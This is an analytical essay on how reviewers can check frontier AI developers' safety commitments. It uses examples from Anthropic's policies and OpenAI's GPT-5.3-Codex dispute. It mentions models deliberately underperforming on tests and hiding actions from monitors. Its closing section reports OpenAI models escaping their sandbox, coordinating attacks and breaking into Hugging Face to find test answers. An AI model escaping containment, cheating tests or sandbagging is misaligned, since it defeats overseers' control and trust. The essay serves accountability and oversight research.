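Ten days before the first part of the security prototype was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to free resources for a wider programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. That may well have been the right decision, since no company has unlimited security engineers. But Anthropic's reason was its priorities, not the difficulty of the work, so a reviewer would want to know why it couldn't hire more people or move them from other work.

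The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had run a new oversight process on a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. Stopping is reasonable if the process works, but a process that can't detect problems would also have found nothing. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It has promised to try not to drop goals because it can't meet them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so here.

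The goals in Anthropic's Roadmap are evidence of what is feasible, even though nobody can enforce them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that they are "public goals" but not "commitments", and that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left on releasing models. But once Anthropic has written that it is "highly confident" of finishing something by a certain date, it can't easily claim later that the work was impossible. If the goals were binding, the company would have a reason to choose easier ones, and its dates would be weaker evidence of what it could do.

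Anthropic's largest security goal, to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, is due on 1 July 2027. But according to the Roadmap, Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and in November the company disclosed that it had met its automated research threshold on the basis of expected future models. The models that most need the extra security could therefore arrive months before it is in place. Anthropic could speed up the security work, rely on interim measures or hold back the models, and in November it decided to wait, at least for a few weeks.

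### Delay as a safeguard

A developer whose safeguards aren't ready can postpone training or release almost immediately and without new technology, so lack of time excuses the developer only if there is also a good reason not to wait.

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company had decided to hold its next generation of models to a stricter standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News reported that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

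Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. OpenAI's pause in the summer, by contrast, followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thought the effect was much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

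The number is so small because Anthropic has delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods until January and then use them in that run.

Other measures have a larger effect in the group's modelling. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate how such a limit would affect the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly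 improve their successors.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
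| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the waiting periods recur as models improve, while the six-week delay happens once. The figures are also highly uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they come from the same group or its model.

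The two-to-three-day estimate measures how much later the danger arrives, but not how much better prepared Anthropic will be when it does. Suppose six weeks of security work cuts the chance that a foreign state steals the new model from 10% to 6%. That benefit is the same whether dangerous capabilities arrive two days later or forty. The estimate matters more to people outside the company. A government or hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks gains only two or three days from the six-week delay.

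The delay is about as useful as what Anthropic achieves during it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he said companies needed to use the time to introduce "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

Others think a small slowdown is the wrong response. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compares Amodei's proposals to slowing to 85. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

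Amodei responds to such demands by arguing that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The company can evidently stop, so "infeasible" is mainly a judgement about what its rivals would do. Evidence about Anthropic's engineering can't establish whether that judgement is right.

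A company's earlier decisions can make waiting easier or harder. Anthropic's original policy promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a later version dropped this promise. A developer that has spent its reserves and promised customers a new model by spring may be right that it can't afford to wait, but a reviewer should be no more sympathetic to it than to one that started building its filter too late.

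### What should the developer have known?

A developer's actual knowledge comes from its test results, staff warnings and past incidents. Lawyers also use the term "constructive knowledge" for what someone would have known if they had made reasonable enquiries. Australia's workplace safety law takes both into account.

Constructive knowledge creates a duty to investigate, which grows with the harm that might result. A reviewer has to ask whether the developer had a reason to look, what a reasonable investigation would have involved, and what it would probably have found. A developer that skipped a proper test was careless, but if the test would have missed the danger, running it would not have changed what the developer knew. Anthropic accepts a version of this duty in its policy by promising to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds. The wording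 is good because it commits staff to looking for evidence that a model is dangerous rather than for reassurance.

It can also be unclear what a company knows. According to Collman and colleagues, the petroleum industry often calls a risk "unknown" if the organisation didn't expect it, even if someone there knew about it. The risk becomes "known" once the company has documented it and managers have either accepted it or planned how to reduce it. Courts, however, usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so an engineer's warning can count as the company's knowledge even if it never reached the executives.

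Capability tests can only show the least that a model can do. Testers may not find the right way to draw out an ability, and Collman and colleagues warn that highly capable models may deliberately underperform. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its new model could help someone build a weapon. Its test catches 70% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the test finds nothing, the developer still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, but it should know that the chance is about 7%.

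A test that flags too many models is no better. Suppose it catches every dangerous model but also flags 90% of the safe ones. A positive result then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 22%. Anthropic described a similar "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026. Its models did so well on most quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

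Slow studies are still worth doing, but bad results stay useful for longer than good ones. If an old model gave dangerous help, its more capable successor almost certainly could too, but a finding that the old model didn't is little evidence about the successor. A developer that has to decide before the results arrive should therefore plan for a bad result.

Anthropic says it adopted the relevant safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. This seems the right standard for safeguards that are cheap or already built, because the developer at least knows that it hasn't ruled out the danger. For an expensive safeguard, the developer has to include the 7% or 22% when it compares cost and risk. Ambiguous test results help a developer if its duty begins only when someone proves that its model has crossed a threshold, but hurt it if it has to argue that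 the model is safe.

### Judging a decision after the disaster

Reviewers often examine a decision because something has gone wrong, so they know an outcome that the developer didn't know when making it. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once it has happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements about precautions. Participants had to decide whether a city should pay someone to tend a bridge through the winter to reduce the risk of flood damage to property along the river. One group saw a slide show of an administrative hearing held before the winter. A second saw a trial held after a flood, with the same expert testimony. A third saw the same trial, but at the end the judge warned them that it is hard to judge how likely something was once it has happened.

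Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of people asked before a flood thought that the city should take a precaution against it, while 56.9% of those in the two trial groups, who were asked afterwards, thought that it should have done so. The trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. A warning from the judge made no significant difference.

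Slide shows are much simpler than real trials, so the effect on an actual jury could be larger or smaller. But the result is worrying for anyone reviewing an AI developer. A developer estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack has very little evidence, unlike the city, which could consult records from past winters. With so little evidence, a reviewer's estimate can drift further towards the known outcome.

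People are right to change their minds somewhat after a disaster. Suppose experts think the yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an average of 5.5%. If the accident happens in the first year, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to about 9.2%. The developer should use 9.2% when it plans for next year. A reviewer who asks whether the developer took enough care last year should still use 5.5%.

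Hindsight can also make a bad decision look good. A release with a 10% chance of causing a disaster will turn out fine nine times in ten, and a company that reviews only its accidents will learn nothing from those nine.

In negligence cases, courts judge a decision by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. For instance, a company might put a model into internal use in March after finding nothing wrong with it, and in May outside researchers might publish a new method that reveals the model can hide its actions from monitors. The company wasn't negligent in March unless it should have found the method itself.

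Anthropic has promised to consider later information when it reviews certain decisions to use models internally. If it starts using a model internally between Risk Reports, and the model is risky enough to fall within the next report's scope, that report must discuss how the company made the decision and whether the decision appears reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information" that has emerged since. In the example, the company might have to say that its March decision now looks wrong, even though nobody was careless. This helps in deciding what to do with the model next and makes it harder for the company to stay quiet about a mistake. But the promise covers only these internal decisions, and a reader could mistake an honest "we would not do this again" for an admission of negligence. Anthropic could prevent that misreading by giving two verdicts, one based on what it knew in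 March and one on what it knows now.

### Records that fix the date

To judge a decision by the information available at the time, a reviewer needs documents from before the outcome was known. These would be the most useful:

| Dated record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Test results, with the methods and effort used | What the developer knew, and whether it looked properly |
| Warnings from staff and outsiders, with the replies | When the developer first had a reason to act |
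| Safeguards it considered, with estimated costs and lead times | When work could have started, and why it didn't |
| Training and release schedules, with every change | Whether the developer created its own time pressure |
| Decision-makers' estimates of the chance of serious harm | How large the risk appeared before anyone knew the outcome |

Anthropic already publishes part of this. Its Roadmap archive keeps the original wording of each goal, with the target date and any statement of confidence. Since July 2026, each Risk Report has also described the company's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report may include newer information, but not necessarily all of it. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, mainly to detect theft, sabotage and similar problems. These records could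 also help a reviewer establish who knew what, and when.

A developer can alter its own records, so a reviewer also needs proof that they are as old as they appear. The developer could leave sealed copies with an outside body or publish a cryptographic hash of each document, a short code computed from its text that changes if the text is edited. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but the reviewer can check that it matches the document if the developer later hands it over.

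Anthropic's training delay shows why this matters. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said that an industry-wide pause would need a credible way to show that companies had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. An October schedule listing the next pretraining run for November would largely answer the commenter's question, provided that Anthropic could prove when it was written.

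## How can a capability-triggered commitment be worded so that it can be checked?

Dated records help a reviewer only if the developer was clear about what it promised to do and when. Many promises in safety frameworks are capability-triggered commitments, often called if-then commitments. The developer commits that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will have certain safeguards in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. This form appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because they can still agree on what should happen if it does.

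A reviewer may need to check nine parts of a capability-triggered commitment: the capability, the evidence that shows it, the safety margin, who decides, the required action, the deadline, the exceptions, the record kept, and the rule for amending the text. If any of these is vague, it can make the whole commitment impossible to check.

### What goes wrong when a part is vague

If a developer makes a commitment about models that "significantly speed up research", one reviewer might apply it to a model that saves each researcher an hour a week, and another only to a model that does the work of ten people. The developer can reduce this disagreement by describing the capability as a task and stating how well the model must do it and how much human help is allowed.

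Even when a capability is well defined, there needs to be an agreed way to show whether a model has it. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Its models already scored near the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey because the lowest answer to the key question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. If Anthropic had stated beforehand how low the probability had to be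 to rule out the capability, it would have needed a survey that could measure probabilities that low.

Developers test at intervals and models improve in between, so without a safety margin, a model may have a capability for months before a test reveals it.

A commitment should also name the person who decides, so that a reviewer knows whom to ask. Under Anthropic's current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions, proposes changes to the policy, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". But someone with all these powers can settle most doubts in the company's favour. The company could send doubtful cases to someone else, or treat the commitment as triggered whenever there is doubt.

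A developer that promises to "strengthen security" can keep that promise with a minor change, such as new locks. It can be more specific by listing the controls it will use or by describing a result, such as keeping out criminal groups. A reviewer can check a list quickly, but an attacker may get in through something that isn't on it. A promised result covers those gaps, but someone has to test whether the developer has achieved it.

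When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of "determining" that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If the company takes four months to decide, it still has 30 days to publish. Such a delay could be innocent. Zinner reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A deadline that ran from a test result, or from the first day of internal use, would be harder to postpone.

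An exception such as "unless a competitor is ahead" needs a way to measure whether a competitor is ahead and a rule on who has to prove that one is. Otherwise the developer can invoke the exception without evidence, and the reviewer has no evidence to dispute it.

The commitment should also list the records that the developer must keep. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the end of the three-month interval in its policy. The lapse was trivial, but the company could identify it only because staff knew the dates and the policy gave a specific interval instead of just requiring "regular testing".

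The amendment rule affects every other part, because a developer can rewrite any part it finds inconvenient. A reviewer needs to know who can change the text, how much notice they must give, and whether a change covers models already in training.

### The automated research threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which shows how hard it is to specify the capability and the evidence for it in advance.

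| Version | What the threshold describes | How Anthropic judges it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own; nothing yet on AI research | Set tasks and methods, with a sixfold buffer |
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress | The same kind of case |
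| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | An assessment in its Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | Doubled progress in AI capabilities, as distinct from doubled productivity | The same |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubled progress linked to automation | The same, using an observed or expected pace |

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the most specific about testing. It gave sample tasks and instructed testers to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. It also required the warning threshold to be set so that a model reaching it was supposed to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from dangerous capabilities. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic also had to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model just below the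 warning threshold would be retested at four times its current effective compute, before the dangerous level at six times.

To establish that buffer, Anthropic had to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and it couldn't do this with any confidence. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on "rough predictions" instead.

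The version published that month dropped the specified tests and the sixfold figure. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. This was harder to check, because a reviewer had to judge what was sufficient rather than whether a buffer was sixfold. But it put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which could no longer rely on a model having passed a particular test.

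In the same version, Anthropic added the threshold for AI research and demoted the autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare safeguards faster, but the stricter safeguards would no longer be automatic.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research, and wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month, it rewrote the threshold in terms of pace, as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic confirmed in April that it meant overall progress.

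### What counts as double?

A developer can now meet the threshold in two ways, one of which is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for up to five times what those employees cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would count. No developer will replace its whole research staff just to test this, so a reviewer would have to rely on an estimate.

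A company could also pass the point of danger without replacing all its researchers. METR objected to Anthropic's February assessment partly because the assessment concentrated on full automation. If AI systems ran every experiment and analysed the results while humans chose only the overall direction, research could still speed up enormously.

The other way is for the rate of progress to double. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means making an 81-fold gain in one year. Someone who took "double" to mean twice nine would look for an 18-fold gain, which is only about a third faster than normal.

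This also explains why doubling progress is much harder than doubling productivity. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in the year to reach 81-fold progress overall, and a 27-fold improvement is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so extra labour doesn't speed them up in proportion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, and tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, and perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas. A reviewer who thought the threshold was about productivity would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had crossed it when its staff were only twice as productive.

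The baseline is just as important. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to a fourfold gain a year without AI, but is 16-fold with it. On a logarithmic scale, that is double the expected rate but only about 26% faster than a past best of ninefold a year, so the threshold isn't met.

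In July 2026, Anthropic decided that AI does not meet the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, because the trend may then just continue. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. Anthropic conceded that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

An outsider could measure the pace of progress if everyone agreed on an index. The expected pace without AI can only be guessed, and deciding what caused any speed-up takes judgement. The policy makes the cause easier to judge by requiring only that it be "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, but further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues. Access to confidential data doesn't remove these difficulties. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration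 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Since the July version, Anthropic can also treat the threshold as crossed because it *expects* progress to double. This is sensible, because benchmarks show a faster trend only after the research behind it is over. But as Zinner points out, when the company used this option in November, it didn't state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Nobody can later check whether such a forecast was right. A forecast of, say, an 81-fold gain between July 2026 and July 2027 could be checked, even if Anthropic gave it only to an external reviewer to keep it from competitors.

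### A security standard that changed eight days before it applied

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then, the only insiders the footnote explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded every sophisticated insider and every state-compromised one, so the standard no longer had to stop a highly skilled employee stealing the weights for her own purposes. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

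Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological and chemical threat it had in mind required many people to have a model without working safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which gets past a public model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. In AI research, the main danger was that models would sabotage work inside the company, which they could do without being stolen.

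These arguments are reasonable, though one thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. The timing is harder to defend, because none of the published reasons depends on anything that happened in May. Anthropic could have made the same change months earlier, when it would have looked like an ordinary correction. It also didn't state whether its safeguards would have met the old standard, so a reviewer can't tell whether it removed a pointless requirement or one it was about to miss.

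Anthropic's current amendment rule would allow the same thing again, because a new version can take effect on the day of publication. A better rule would require advance notice of any change that weakens a commitment. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to publish the new footnote by 21 February for it to apply on 22 May. The rule could also require the company to report, with each change, whether it would have complied with the old text. Changes that strengthen a commitment could take effect immediately, but a change that strengthened some requirements and weakened others would need notice, since a company could otherwise hide a weaker rule among stricter ones.

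### Rewriting a vague promise

A hypothetical developer promises, "We will adopt appropriate security as soon as feasible." On 10 November, its current model completes 17 of 50 research projects in an internal test. In March, a new model completes 26, and all the researchers start using it the same day. In June, the company begins requiring two people to approve every copy of its weights. In October, hackers it has hired try to steal the weights and fail.

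Two reviewers look into it. One thinks eleven months was much too long. The other thinks the company did well to finish by October because good security engineers are scarce. They can't tell from the promise which of them is right, or even whether the duty began in November or March. The table shows the promise rewritten one part at a time.

| Part | New wording | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "A model that can complete week-long research projects without human help." | Which abilities matter |
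| Evidence | "It completes at least 25 of 50 secret projects, using the tools our staff use. If we haven't tested a model, we treat it as having completed 25." | Whether 26 is enough, and what happens if nobody runs the test |
| Safety margin | "Our duty to improve security begins when any model completes 15." | Whether the company should have started in November |
| Who decides | "An outside tester sets the projects and reports the score. Our executives can't overrule it." | Whose score counts |
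| Required action | "Two people approve every copy of the weights, and ten hired experts with €1 million and three months fail to steal them." | What "appropriate security" means |
| Deadline | "As soon as feasible, and within 180 days of the first score of 15 or more. Until we finish, only the test team may use a model that scores 25." | How long is too long, and what happens in the meantime |
| Exceptions | "One extension of 60 days, if equipment we ordered in the first 30 days arrives late. A competitor's release is not a reason." | Which excuses count |
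| Record | "We keep the scores, equipment orders and hackers' report for five years, and publish a hash of each on the day we receive it." | How a reviewer can confirm the dates |
| Amendment | "Any change that weakens this promise needs 90 days' notice and doesn't affect a duty that has already begun." | Which version applies |

Under the new wording, the 180 days start with the score of 17 on 10 November and end on 9 May, or on 8 July if the company qualifies for the extension. The company didn't pass the attack test until October, so it was late even with the extension. It also broke the interim restriction in March by letting all its researchers use a model that had scored 26. Both reviewers would find the same two breaches without having to agree about how scarce security engineers are.

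The commitment still includes the phrase "as soon as feasible" so that a company able to finish in 100 days can't wait until day 179. Reviewers might disagree about whether a particular company delayed unnecessarily, but that no longer prevents them from enforcing the final date.

They could also disagree about whether the promise was a good one. Perhaps 15 projects was the wrong trigger, or ten experts were too few. A cautious company lawyer might have asked for 400 days instead of 180. But readers can see a weak number and compare it with a competitor's, which they can't do when both companies promise only "appropriate security".

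The safety margin also has to allow for how long the security work takes. If the work takes 180 days and models usually go from 15 projects to 25 in 120 days, the developer will have to restrict a model for about two months or start the work at a lower score.

### Should developers fix their tests in advance?

The case for flexible wording is strongest for tests, because they become outdated. Once every new model completes nearly all the projects on a list, the score no longer shows which models are more dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn more broadly that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its predefined tests in 2024. It said its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one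 in advance, and that a predefined test could miss a new risk or signal danger too early.

Fixed rules can also misdirect effort. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. Its original autonomy threshold would have required stricter safeguards, and months of engineering work, for abilities that it later decided didn't need them. A list of security controls carries the same risk, because staff may perfect the listed controls while an attacker looks for a weakness the list doesn't cover.

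Strict consequences may make a company's assessments less honest, because employees have a reason to avoid a finding that would stop a release. When Anthropic surveyed employees about Claude Opus 4.6, it told them that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a stricter safety level. METR thought it plausible that this nudged them towards answers that would rule out the stricter level.

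These are good reasons to let developers change their tests and, sometimes, their safeguards. They don't justify vagueness about the other parts of a commitment, such as deadlines, named decision-makers and notice periods, which don't become obsolete as models improve. A developer could leave the choice of test open and still promise that an outsider will run it within 30 days of a model's first internal use.

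Developers can also tie commitments to early-warning capabilities, which are easier to measure than the dangerous capability and appear before it. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomy worked this way. Its current policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research may be sensible, with less demanding safeguards attached. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one possible measure, the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. A company might promise to start building its next level of security when that share reaches half. It could still manipulate the figure, for instance by changing what counts as research. But a false alarm would do only modest harm, because the company would just be starting its preparations early.

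Anthropic has replaced one trigger that was hard to check with one that is easier. Its old policy required a written case about the risk that a model would pursue harmful goals of its own, if that model could automate entry-level research. As it became harder to tell whether a model had that ability, the company promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Reviewers can usually tell whether one model is clearly better than another, and they no longer have to decide whether it could do a junior researcher's job. This worked partly because a report takes little effort, whereas a company would be far less willing to halt training whenever a model was clearly better than the last one.

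When a test needs replacing, a fixed procedure can prevent the change from moving the threshold. Before October 2024, Anthropic switched to different autonomy tasks without updating its policy. It believed the new tasks were better, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it had to be updated. A developer could avoid this doubt by promising to run the old and new tests on the same models and publish both sets of scores. If a model that just reaches the old trigger of 15 out of 50 projects completes 6 of 60 harder ones, the new trigger should be 6. One model's result could be a fluke, or the developer could have picked a test that suits that model, so the developer should run both tests on several models before retiring the old one.

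Sometimes there is no good test to switch to, and the commitment needs a default assumption about whether the ability is present. If an untestable ability counts as absent, a developer benefits from having poor tests. As with ambiguous test results, it makes sense to assume that the ability is present when the safeguard is easy to adopt, such as an outside review or an early start on security. Before a long halt to training, a developer could reasonably require some evidence of danger, provided that it had seriously looked for it.

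## What have checks after the fact found?

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with its safety framework in 2024. Since then, a watchdog group, journalists, outside researchers and California's Attorney General have compared other decisions with developers' promises. They found a few fairly clear breaches, mostly of precise promises, but left several disputes unresolved because nobody outside the company involved could settle them.

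A retrospective check has five steps:

1. Fix which version of the framework applied on the day of the decision, including any separate document the company wrote for legal purposes.
2. Establish whether the model met the trigger.
3. Compare what the text required with what the developer did.
4. Test any exception the developer claims. Was it in the text beforehand, and do the facts fit it?
5. Separate a breach of procedure from a failure to reduce risk.

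The last step is needed because a company can, for example, publish a report late without endangering anyone. It also helps to be clear whether a check tested the wording of a promise, the procedure, the developer's judgement of the risk, or the feasibility of doing more.

### The clause about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by skipping safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

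OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was last updated in April 2025, so it is easy to tell which version applies. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards protect the company from the model itself, which might deceive its users or sabotage research.

There is little dispute about what OpenAI did, either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had been monitoring internal use for five months. But the monitoring ran after the fact, so it couldn't prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would. That comes close to conceding that OpenAI had not met the requirement, if the requirement applied.

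OpenAI said the safeguard requirement didn't apply. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

In the framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, not the one that lists the required safeguards. A separate table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity clause adds little. In OpenAI's favour, the only reason the framework gives for wanting these safeguards in cybersecurity does involve autonomy. Midas's reading is the more natural one, but the doubt is not OpenAI's alone. *OpenAI rewrote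 its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary of the 2025 text, listed the misalignment safeguards as "probably" required.

Midas also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. This is a good point, because a company that interprets its rule in the same document that announces the release has an obvious interest in an interpretation that allows the release.

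Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. Its system card contains evidence both ways. US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

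OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had treated autonomy the way it treated cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

California's Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The check tested the wording and, to some extent, the risk judgement. Nobody examined whether OpenAI could feasibly have had better internal monitoring in place by February.

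### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their sealed test environment to the outside. They used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

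Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several safety experts thought the models must have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

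Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he pointed out that the flaws they exploited might not have covered every level of severity. This doubt applies only to the first way of crossing the threshold. For the second, a reviewer would have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It had promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the framework. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. It gave no level for the more capable unreleased model also involved, so the public can't tell whether that model met the trigger.

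The breach is also a new test of February's dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity, and the agents had attacked for about two and a half days without human direction. If that counts as long-range autonomy, the framework required misalignment safeguards even under OpenAI's reading. OpenAI could still reply that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". In August OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all use of models with tools. Public documents therefore show a gap in monitoring, but they don't show that the framework required OpenAI to close it.

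### Did OpenAI halt work on Astra?

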